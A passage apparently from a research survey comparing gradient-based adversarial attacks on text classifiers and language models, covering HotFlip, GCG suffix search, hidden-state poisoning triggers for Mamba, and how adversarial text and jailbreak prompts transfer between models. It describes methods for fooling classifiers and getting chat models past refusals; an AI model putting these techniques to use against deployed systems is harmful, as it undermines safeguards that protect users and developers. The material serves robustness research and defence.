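| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | None | Close synonyms | MR: CNN 96, LSTM 96, BERT 87 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Genetic search | None | Synonyms | SST-2: CNN 62, LSTM 60, small Transformer 73, BERT 41 |
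| Michel and colleagues | HotFlip score | Position and replacement | Three swaps with near neighbours | French, words: LSTM 15, Transformer 19 |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | HotFlip | Position and replacement | Whole words | Yelp: LSTM 16, BERT 72 |
| *TextBugger* | White-box TextBugger | Position | Misspellings and similar words | Toxic comments: CNN 83, LSTM 95 |
| Yoo and colleagues | Greedy search in gradient order | Position | HowNet substitutes | Yelp: LSTM 90, BERT 78 |

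The list of permitted replacements can affect an attack's success far more than the architecture does. When Yoo and colleagues attacked words in deletion order, they fooled BERT on 33.7% of Yelp reviews using neighbours from a set of word vectors, 54.3% using WordNet synonyms and 91.9% using HowNet substitutes. Success rates against the LSTM were 15, 21 and 3 points higher, respectively, so the two models would look almost equally vulnerable in a study that used only HowNet.

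Vocabulary and embeddings can change an attack's edits even when the rules look the same. When BERT splits a word into several tokens, Yoo and colleagues average the gradient over them, so a long word with only one sensitive part can rank lower. The older classifiers often start with ready-made GloVe vectors, while BERT learns its embeddings during pretraining. Michel and colleagues found nearest neighbours in each model's own embedding space. In five of the six settings, the edited source sentences resembled the originals less for the Transformer than for the LSTM, so the changes to the Transformer's inputs may have been slightly larger.

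Clean accuracy matters because a less accurate model may have more texts close to the point where its prediction changes, but accuracy cannot explain every difference in robustness. Hsieh and colleagues' small BERT was less accurate than their LSTM (87.3% against 90.7%) but harder to fool, while Zhang and colleagues' small Transformer was easier to fool than models of nearly equal accuracy. These opposite results also make it unlikely that self-attention always affects robustness in the same way.

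Text length affects how well an attack works. An attack limited to changing 25% of the words can change two in an eight-word sentence and fifty in a 200-word review, and a longer text gives it more positions to rank. In Yoo and colleagues' HowNet results for BERT, ranking words by gradient did much worse than ranking them by deletion on the long Yelp reviews, but better on the short MR sentences. If a Transformer is tested on reviews and an LSTM on sentences, the effect of text length could be mistaken for a difference in architecture.

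Fine-tuned BERT was harder to fool than an LSTM with synonym swaps in most of the sentiment experiments, including Yang and colleagues' exhaustive tests. This conclusion holds despite the search problem, but it applies to pretrained BERT and does not extend to SNLI. HotFlip's high success rate on BERT is still evidence that the method works on Transformers, since a robust model or a weak search could only have lowered that rate. The comparisons do not support a general ranking of the architectures by gradient quality. In the best-matched comparison, Yoo and colleagues' test on Yelp, BERT's gradient was about as useful as the LSTM's for choosing which words to change, but the test did not measure how well either gradient ranks the replacements.

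## Tests on larger language models and other recent architectures

Developers now also fine-tune language models with billions of parameters as classifiers, whereas BERT-base has about 110 million. A common gradient attack on these larger models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Cardoso and colleagues point out that GCG takes its swap score from HotFlip.

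### How GCG searches

GCG usually leaves the original text unchanged and adds a short run of tokens, often at the end. It uses one backward pass to estimate the loss for possible swaps at all the added positions, and keeps the k tokens with the best estimates at each position. It then tests a random batch of swaps from these shortlists on the model, makes the swap with the best true loss and repeats the process from the new text.

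With ten added tokens and k = 256, GCG's shortlists contain 2,560 swaps, about 0.5% of all possible swaps for a vocabulary of 50,000. A batch of 128 tests about 5% of the shortlisted swaps. HotFlip's original search relies on the order of its estimates, but GCG uses its estimates only to shortlist swaps for testing.

Because the attack tests candidate swaps before choosing one, it can succeed even with an inaccurate gradient. Suppose that 0.5% of all swaps would improve the loss, and that a rough gradient raises this share to 2% among the shortlisted ones. With 128 tests, the attack finds at least one improvement with probability 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%, compared with about 47% without the gradient. With 1,000 tests, both probabilities are at least 99%, and the gradient helps only if its candidates bring larger improvements. A high success rate is therefore weaker evidence of an accurate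 gradient when the attacker can test more swaps.

### How rough the gradient can be

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tests this tolerance by replacing the backward pass with a linear prediction,

ĝ = Ah + b

where h is a vector from one of the model's middle layers, which the forward pass computes anyway. To fit A and b for GCG, the researchers ran the ordinary attack for 25 steps on 80 prompts and recorded the true gradients. They added copies with one random token changed, which gave 16,640 examples, and fitted the prediction by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients.

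They also scaled each token's gradient to length 1. GCG loses nothing by this, because it makes a separate shortlist for each position.

The predictions were far from exact in tests on Qwen2.5-3B. Their cosine similarity to the true gradient averaged between 0.33 and 0.43, and 59% to 65% of their entries had the right sign, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests used attacks that change the embeddings directly, so the figures for GCG may differ.

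A predicted gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the true gradient can still produce a useful shortlist of tokens. If the candidate embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the scores from the two gradients would have a correlation of 0.4. In a vocabulary of 150,000, about 11 of the 64 tokens with the best predicted scores would be in the top 1% by the true gradient, compared with fewer than one of 64 random tokens on average. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide.

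The table shows success rates in per cent on a benchmark of adversarial prompts for chat models. The embedding attacks follow the gradient without testing alternatives. They used fewer of the prompts, so only the columns for each model are comparable.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B: true gradient | Qwen3-4B: predicted | Qwen2.5-3B: true gradient | Qwen2.5-3B: predicted | Llama-2-7B: true gradient | Llama-2-7B: predicted |
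|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5.0 | 4.4 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| One embedding step | 12.6 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| Ten embedding steps | 35.6 | 3.9 | 72.1 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 15.4 |

GCG remained almost as effective and processed about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. Attacks that applied changes without testing them lost more effectiveness, especially over ten steps, probably because each wrong step led to another. GCG tests its candidates first, so it can discard bad ones.

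The experiment doesn't show how much GCG needs the gradient, because its random control added one random suffix and never tested alternatives. *PAL* (2024) includes such a test for an improved version of GCG. On Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded in 94% of cases when it used the gradient to shortlist candidates, and in 78% when it picked candidates at random and tested them in the same way. The gradient therefore helped, but most of the success was possible without it.

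A prediction closer to the true gradient did not always produce a stronger attack either. In one test of a single embedding step on Qwen2.5-3B, attacks using a predictor with a cosine similarity of 0.39 to the true gradient succeeded on 12.6% of prompts, while those using a predictor with a similarity of 0.33 succeeded on 20.7%. Attacks using the true gradient itself succeeded on 6.1%. One possible reason is that the predictors learned from gradients at many points along earlier attacks, so their output may resemble an average slope, whereas the true gradient describes only the slope at the starting point.

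### Where the search stalls

Even with exact tests, a greedy search can reach a text that it cannot improve. To examine this, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text on 50 mostly difficult features in Gemma 2 2B. Half of the runs started from text written by a language model and half from random tokens.

Runs from the same starting text often reached very different final activations. The median spread was 20% of the highest activation that a search of existing text had found for that feature. Starting from model-written text worked better than starting from random text in 62% of comparisons. A penalty for unlikely text, which might have kept the search from getting stuck, made the results worse as its weight increased.

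Cardoso and colleagues conclude that GCG gets stuck in local minima, texts that no single swap can improve. The spread between runs fits this explanation, but a search can also stop because its shortlists miss the useful swaps. A researcher could distinguish the two by testing every possible swap on a text where GCG has stopped. For ten tokens and Gemma's vocabulary, this would take about 2.6 million forward passes. If no swap helps, the text is a local minimum, and even a perfect ranking of single swaps would not have improved it.

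Their method, ADAPT, addresses both possible causes. It first builds several different texts with a gradient-free beam search and then improves them separately, so the search can continue if one text stops improving. About half of its later steps use gradient shortlists, and the rest take candidates from the model's own predictions, which can supply tokens that the gradient ranks too low. ADAPT found a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of 486 features. Because ADAPT changes the starting texts, the candidates and the selection at once, this result doesn't show how much of GCG's weakness came from the gradient.

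A classifier is an easier target in one respect, because the attacker only has to raise the loss enough to change the predicted category. A search that stalls before reaching the highest possible loss may therefore already have succeeded.

### Classifiers with millions to billions of parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of GCG on classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten sizes of the Pythia language model, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They added a classification layer to each model and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples per task.

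Two of the tasks were detecting spam and judging the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. Two others were choosing which of two conversations had the more helpful assistant, and which had the less harmful one. Only the Pythia models did the last two tasks, which were checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer.

The attack added ten tokens to each text and optimized them separately for each one. It shortlisted 256 tokens per position and ran 128 tests per step. It ran for ten steps on the spam, IMDB and password tasks and two steps on the others, so success rates are not comparable across all the tasks.

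Larger models were sometimes harder to fool, but not reliably. On IMDB, GCG succeeded on nearly 100% of reviews for the smallest Pythia model and fewer than 20% for the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often on the 6.7-billion-parameter model than on one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference in the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones seemed harder to fool on IMDB and the harmlessness task but not on spam.

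This uneven pattern also appeared with two gradient-free attacks, BEAST and RandomToken, so poor gradients in some models do not seem to explain it. BEAST builds the added text one token at a time from the suggestions of a small language model. RandomToken replaces all ten added tokens with random ones up to 1,280 times and stops at the first success.

On three tasks, GCG ran for at most ten steps, or 1,280 tests, which was also the maximum for RandomToken. But RandomToken starts afresh each time, while GCG builds on its best text so far. GCG's advantage over RandomToken would therefore come partly from the gradient and partly from keeping earlier improvements.

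Howe and colleagues found a much more regular relationship between success and the amount of computation. They describe it with the formula

p/(1 − p) = 10ᵇκᵃ

where p is the success rate, κ is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. If a were 1, doubling the computation would double the odds of success, and a success rate of 10% would rise to 18%. Many texts that survived a short attack therefore fell to a longer one. Larger Pythia models needed more steps than smaller ones to reach the same success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers.

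Adversarial training improved robustness more, and more consistently, than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more training texts with GCG, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean text. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but training them took more computation.

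Gradient masking cannot account for all of this improvement, because training against GCG also protected the classifiers from BEAST. On the spam task, when GCG inserted its tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, but some small ones gained little from the training. No model reliably resisted GCG when it inserted the tokens at the start. The attacker also kept an advantage at every model size on this task, because it could offset a doubling of adversarial training with less than twice the computation.

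### Synonym swaps without re-testing

A second study, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), covers a similar range of model sizes but uses an attack that relies more directly on the gradient. It tests three families of fine-tuned Transformers. T5 has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer, while OPT and Llama have only a decoder.

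The attack uses the gradient to pick an influential word and lists similar words as candidate replacements. It then measures how far each replacement would move the text's embeddings along the gradient. If these are the input embeddings, as the description suggests, this measure ranks the candidates for a word exactly as the HotFlip score does. The attack makes the swap with the largest value and repeats, without comparing the candidates' true losses. As printed, the rule takes the absolute value of this measure, so it could choose a swap that the gradient predicts will lower the loss.

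The table shows success rates in per cent for some of the models. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the DBpedia task is to identify the topic of an encyclopedia entry.

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million | 84.9 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5, 770 million | 83.1 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5, 11 billion | 66.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
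| OPT, 125 million | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13.0 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

The largest T5's 8.1% on AG News is calculated from its accuracies before and after the attack, because the printed 15.3% also counts texts that the model had already misclassified. Its 66.0% on IMDB is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 47.5% for this model and lists 66.0% for Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions.

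Yang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust than encoder-decoder models. Their results support this on the three tasks with two categories, where T5 was far easier to fool. But on AG News and DBpedia, which have more categories, the largest T5 was the hardest to fool. Model size had no consistent effect either. Larger T5 models were much harder to fool on AG News and DBpedia, but on SST-2 the 770-million-parameter T5 was easier to fool than either the smallest or the largest.

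The low success rates on OPT and Llama may be partly due to a weak attack. On IMDB, the attack changed 7% to 14% of the words for the T5 models but only 3% to 7% for the OPT models. It may have stopped early on OPT or had fewer acceptable replacements. OPT's gradient may also have been less useful. The results include no random replacements or exact tests for comparison, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Yang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that larger models' gradients may select words more precisely, but they did not compare estimated and true losses.

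In another experiment, OPT used a classification layer instead of answering with a word such as "positive". The attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 23.0% to 31.5% for the 125-million-parameter model, but changed by at most 1.4 percentage points for models with 1.3 billion parameters or more.

Reducing the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 4 barely lowered the attack's success rate. It fell from 82.1% to 81.3% for the 770-million-parameter T5 and from 18.7% to 18.2% for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT.

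### State-space models and hybrids

State-space models process tokens in order and carry a memory forward, as recurrent networks do. The basic update is

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

where h is the memory, x_t is the current token's vector, Ā_t sets how much of the old memory remains and B̄_t sets how the new token enters it. In S4, an early model of this type, these matrices are the same for every token. The update is then linear, so a first-order estimate of a swap's effect on the memory is exact within one S4 layer. Errors come from the nonlinear functions between layers.

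Mamba, a later design, lets the current token change the matrices. The share of the old memory that remains is exp(ΔA), where A is a learned negative number and Δ = ln(1 + eˢ). The number s depends on the token. For a memory entry with A = −1, the share is

exp(−ln(1 + eˢ)) = 1/(1 + eˢ)

This is the same sigmoid curve as in an LSTM's forget gate, so a gradient-flip attack could again give far too low a rank to the tokens that erase most of the memory.

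Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, looked for tokens with this effect. They gave models a research abstract, followed by a trigger phrase and six other abstracts, and then asked true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers. Mamba-2.8B scored 0.242 without a trigger, and seven handwritten triggers lowered its score by 62% on average. Pythia-2.8B, a Transformer trained on the same data, did not get worse on average, but it had started at only 0.033. A stronger Transformer, SmolLM3-3B, stayed above 0.98 throughout, though it had been trained to follow instructions and Mamba had not.

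Le Mercier and colleagues also used Mamba's internal vectors to optimize triggers, but they did not use gradients. One search tested 1,000 random tokens at each of six positions. The other was a genetic algorithm that combined and mutated promising triggers, with a limit of 100,000 queries. Both searched for triggers that left the memory in Mamba's first block nearly the same whether or not the abstract came before the trigger.

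The genetic algorithm achieved this almost perfectly, with a cosine above 0.998, yet most of its triggers did less damage than the handwritten ones. A better gradient would not have helped, because the search had already met its objective. Aiming instead for a large output from the 29th block produced a trigger that did more damage than six of the seven handwritten ones.

Their results for hybrids, which combine state-space layers with attention, also cover only attack success. Jamba-1.7-Mini, in which seven-eighths of the blocks are Mamba blocks, scored at least 0.99 with every handwritten trigger. An optimized trigger reduced its score to zero, but that trigger contained the end-of-text token and had the same effect on Pythia, so the state-space layers may not be responsible. Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, scored between 0.68 and 1.00 with the triggers and 0.89 without one.

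*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) tests an S4 classifier on IMDB, an ordinary classification task, using query-only word substitution attacks. The classifier reached 88.1% accuracy before the attacks. It was vulnerable after standard training, but training that penalized upper bounds on the network's derivatives raised its accuracy under attack to 52.6% for TextFooler and 49.4% for PWWS.

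Bouri and Saoud argue that smaller derivatives make it harder for gradient-based attacks to find damaging edits, but they did not run such an attack. Their bounds, like Lipschitz constants, do not measure gradient quality, and the bounds also predict robustness poorly across architectures. The sum of the bounds was 96.5 for a standard bidirectional LSTM and about 10,475 for a standard CNN, yet PWWS reduced both models' accuracy to below 1%.

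### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Jamba-1.7-Mini and Nemotron-3-Nano are mixture-of-experts models, but the attacks on them used no gradients, so those attacks provide no evidence on gradient quality in this architecture.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model is a likely source of error. Suppose it scores one expert 2.0 and another 1.9, and uses only the higher-scoring one. The gradient then describes only how the first expert responds to a small change. A swap that raises the second score by 0.2 sends the token to the second expert, whose output may be quite different. The model's output can therefore jump, whereas the output of max-pooling stays continuous when a different input becomes the largest. How much this matters depends on how often real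 swaps change the chosen experts, which researchers could count while testing the swaps.

None of the studies above attacks a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the missing tokens over several rounds. If such a model classifies a text in a single pass, the HotFlip score applies unchanged. If it needs several rounds, it chooses discrete tokens between them, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass through those choices. The attacker would then have to approximate the choices, for example with the weighted mixtures of tokens that GBDA uses, which would add an error that a single pass avoids.

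## Adversarial text reused across architectures

Text made with the gradients of a source model can also fool a target model whose gradients the attacker never computes. When this happens, the two models share a weakness, but the target's error doesn't indicate how good its gradient is.

A failed transfer may mean that the target model is robust, that the text exploits a quirk of the source model, or that the attack was weak on the source to begin with. Text made on one network often fails even on a similar one. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested transfer among 63 classifiers. On AG News, examples that fooled one LSTM fooled other LSTMs only 44.8% of the time.

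### Sampling until the target fails

The best-known test of reusing adversarial text between Transformers comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Its attack, GBDA, optimized token probabilities on a GPT-2 classifier. It then sampled texts from those probabilities and submitted each one to a different target classifier, stopping at the first error or after 1,000 texts. The table shows the target classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

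| Target | AG News: clean | AG News: attacked | IMDB: clean | IMDB: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.1 | 8.8 | 93.0 | 8.5 |
| ALBERT | 94.7 | 7.5 | 93.8 | 13.1 |
| RoBERTa | 94.7 | 10.7 | 95.2 | 17.4 |
| XLNet | – | – | 93.8 | 12.1 |

GPT-2 is a decoder, while BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are encoders, so these weaknesses do not depend on whether a model processes text left to right or in both directions.

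The success rates are much higher than a single sample would give. If each sample had an independent 1% chance of fooling BERT, at least one would succeed 63% of the time in 100 samples and more than 99.99% of the time in 1,000. On AG News, the attack queried BERT an average of 107 times per text. If this average includes the 8.8% of texts for which all 1,000 samples failed, those texts account for 88 of the 107 queries, and the rest needed about 21 samples each on average. A few texts that needed many samples may have raised that second average, so it can't be used to determine how often the first sample worked.

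On Yelp, the attack transferred from GPT-2 reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 4.7% for GBDA using BERT's own gradients. GPT-2's gradients are unlikely to be a better guide to BERT than BERT's own. The transferred attack probably did better because it tried more samples than the white-box attack, which stopped after 100.

The transferred texts were also less similar to the originals. On AG News, their average sentence similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.90 when GPT-2 was the target. Weakening the penalty for changes in meaning made the texts transfer better. The experiment has no control that samples 1,000 texts without using GPT-2's gradients, so it is unclear how much those gradients contributed.

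*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also allows several tries. It generates a set of candidate texts without gradients, using a group of source models, and succeeds if any candidate fools the target. The paper describes transfer attacks on text as still underexplored.

### Single tries between older networks and BERT

In *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020), Singh, Joshi and colleagues attacked a CNN and turned the successful edits into general rules. The white-box step ranked words by HotFlip's gradient-based score, then tested the candidates on the CNN. A replacement had to resemble the original word, have the same polarity and be plausible in context according to BERT. One resulting rule replaces "good" with "fantastic" before a noun.

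They applied the rules to Amazon reviews of electronics and tested an LSTM and DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half as many layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Words replaced | CNN (source) | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 88.4 |

With two replacements, the LSTM lost 3.9 points, almost as much as the CNN, and DistilBERT lost 2.6. With three, DistilBERT lost the most (4.6 points). Singh and colleagues credit attention for DistilBERT's resistance to single replacements. Pretraining could also explain it, and they did not test a Transformer without pretraining. They also did not try random synonyms, so some of these small drops might have occurred with any similar edits.

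*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) took adversarial examples that HotFlip had generated against a CNN and two bidirectional LSTMs, one with a self-attention layer, and tested them on BERT. It also tested TextFooler, which uses no gradients, and TYC, which moves embeddings along the gradient, finds the nearest real words and swaps them in one at a time.

At its strongest setting on short Yelp reviews, HotFlip reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 70.8% for the CNN, from 96.6% to 70.6% for the plain LSTM and from 96.8% to 75.3% for the LSTM with attention. The same texts reduced BERT's accuracy less, although Xu, Zhong and colleagues plot its accuracies without giving the numbers. TYC's examples transferred best, HotFlip's transferred poorly and TextFooler's transferred worst. Xu, Zhong and colleagues noticed that TextFooler changes as few words as possible and stops just past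 the point where the source model's prediction changes. That point is rarely exactly the same for a second model.

Their human evaluation suggests that one reason for TYC's success is that it often changed what the reviews meant. At the strongest setting, people recognized the original sentiment in 69% of TextFooler's examples, 57% of HotFlip's and only 33% of TYC's. The better an attack transferred, the more often it had changed the meaning, and in those cases BERT's changed prediction was correct.

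Universal triggers are a stricter test than GBDA's sampling, because one fixed phrase has to work on many texts. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* used gradients to make triggers for an LSTM and for BERT on SST, then tested each model's triggers on the other. The LSTM's triggers lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.9 points on positive sentences and 51.2 on negative ones. BERT's triggers lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41.3 points on positive sentences and 25.3 on negative ones. The average drop over the two categories was almost the same in both directions, at 32.6 points for BERT and 33.3 for the LSTM.

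Yuan and colleagues found that transfer between models on AG News was clearly asymmetric when each adversarial example was tried once. The table shows the percentage of each source model's successful examples that also fooled the target model. The BERT group includes RoBERTa and ALBERT. The examples come from PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms and uses only queries to the model.

| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT group |
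|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT group | 35.7 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Examples made on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs about as often as examples made on CNNs did, but LSTM and CNN examples rarely fooled BERT-type models, probably because BERT is hard to fool with synonyms. This asymmetry is not universal. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which also uses a query-only attack, examples made on BERT reduced an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp to 52.5%, and examples made on the LSTM reduced BERT's to 56.7%.

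### Weaknesses that come from the training data

Models with different architectures often learn from the same texts and can pick up the same misleading patterns. In an extreme case, Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of two SNLI models to choose single words to put in front of the second sentence of each pair. When the second sentence followed from the first, adding "nobody" reduced a third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%. Over the five best trigger words, the third model lost 90.3 points of accuracy, slightly more than either of the two models used to choose the words (88.7 and 89.0). Wallace and colleagues attribute this to known biases in the dataset.

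Transfer was less even in reading comprehension, where the triggers had to make a model give the attacker's chosen answer. For "why" questions, a trigger succeeded 31.6% of the time on the source model and 49.7% on a model with different embeddings. For "who" questions, the rates were 48.3% and 4.2%.

Yuan and colleagues tested an attack that used only the training data, without gradients or a model. They used word counts to measure how strongly each word was associated with each category, then replaced words with synonyms associated with a different category. With up to 30% of the words changed, the attack succeeded on 79.0% of film-review sentences and 39.6% of AG News texts, averaged over all 63 classifiers. Rules derived from the predictions of six source models succeeded on 87.7% and 69.0%. Against BERT, the word-count attack succeeded on 45.1% of the film-review sentences and 19.7%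 of the news texts, compared with 58.3% and 33.0% for the model-derived rules.

Much of what transfers can therefore be found by counting words. This may be true of the rules that Singh and colleagues took from a CNN, in which case the CNN's gradient was convenient for finding them but not necessary.

### Tokenizers and pretraining

To find what else predicts transfer, Yuan and colleagues changed one property of the source model at a time. They compared each transfer rate with the rate between two copies of the target model that differed only in their random starting weights. On AG News with PWWS, a different input unit reduced transfer by 28.6 percentage points, a different architecture by 19.7, different word embeddings by 8.5 and a different number of layers by 6.6. The order was the same on film reviews and with a genetic attack, although no reduction with that attack exceeded 5 points.

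The inputs in this comparison were mostly words or characters, so it does not show how much a difference between two subword vocabularies matters. GBDA's results suggest that it may matter less. RoBERTa uses GPT-2's vocabulary, yet on both AG News and IMDB, adversarial texts made against GPT-2 fooled it less often than they fooled BERT or ALBERT, which use different vocabularies.

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) examined transfer between two sizes of BERT. The attacker sends texts to a target classifier, trains a BERT model to imitate its answers, and uses the copy's gradients to choose which words to misspell. On AG News, typos made on a copy of the same size as the target succeeded 47.5% of the time for BERT-base and 59.3% for BERT-large. With a copy of the other size, the rates were 37.2% and 42.7%. All the copies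 were about equally accurate (89.9% to 91.0%), so poor imitation does not explain the drop. But models of the same size also started from the same public pretrained weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of shared weights.

Triggers found on a pretrained model may not transfer to classifiers built from the same weights. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) searched for triggers on pretrained models that had not yet been adapted to a task. Triggers from RoBERTa-large also worked on BERT-large when the classifier answered by filling in a missing word, as in pretraining. Against classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning, triggers from a similar search did only slightly better than random ones, apparently because fine-tuning had changed the vector on which the classifier bases its answer.

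### Similar representations in chat models

Most recent work on transfer concerns jailbreaks, prompts that make a chat model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG triggers on 13 open models and found that transfer was unreliable. Earlier examples had encouraged the belief that gradient-made triggers transfer easily. For instance, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that a trigger made for GPT-2 worked unchanged on OPT-350M.

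Triggers optimized on Vicuna models sometimes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, but on average they did not raise the success rate against Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one of the Starling models. Triggers also failed to transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction, although the two models share a tokenizer and a developer. This is partly because the attack barely worked even on the model it was optimized on. Triggers optimized on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. The resistant models were all trained on human or automated preferences between answers, while the models trained only on example answers were easier to attack, so the target's training mattered more here than its architecture.

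*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) reports tests of whether jailbreak prompts transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He passed 10,000 harmless prompts through each of 20 models, listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the model's internal vectors, and measured similarity by how much two models' lists overlapped. They then tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made with 33 strategies, on every model. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

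The pattern is less clear for GCG. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, compared similarity with the success rate of transferred GCG prompts. On their main measure of similarity, the rank correlation was 0.91 within model families and −0.34 between them. Three other measures also gave positive correlations within families and negative ones between them. Wertheizer and colleagues emphasize the within-family result, but the between-family result is the relevant one for transfer between architectures.

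The studies may conflict because they measure transfer differently. The success rate is low for any robust target, however similar the source, so differences in robustness between families could hide or reverse the effect of similarity. Angell and colleagues instead measured whether the prompts that worked best on the source were the ones that worked on the target, which depends much less on how many worked overall.

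Angell and colleagues also made models more similar directly. They trained one model on another's answers to harmless instructions, for example Qwen-2.5 7B on answers from Llama-3.1 8B, and mixed in some of the trained model's own refusals. The two models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks made on the imitator worked better on the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that similarity helps attacks transfer, although training on another model's answers may change more than the representations. BERT classifiers showed a similar effect in experiments by He and colleagues, where the attacker trained a copy on the target's answers. When the attacker sent the target five times as many texts, the copy's accuracy on AG News rose from 90.5% to 92.3%, and the success rate on the target of typos made using the copy rose from 47.5% to 53.6%.

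Models can have similar representations without their internal vectors being interchangeable. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimized vectors that enter a language model directly in place of token embeddings. These vectors did not work on other models, even those that use vectors of the same length. Text can transfer more easily because each model converts it into its own embeddings.
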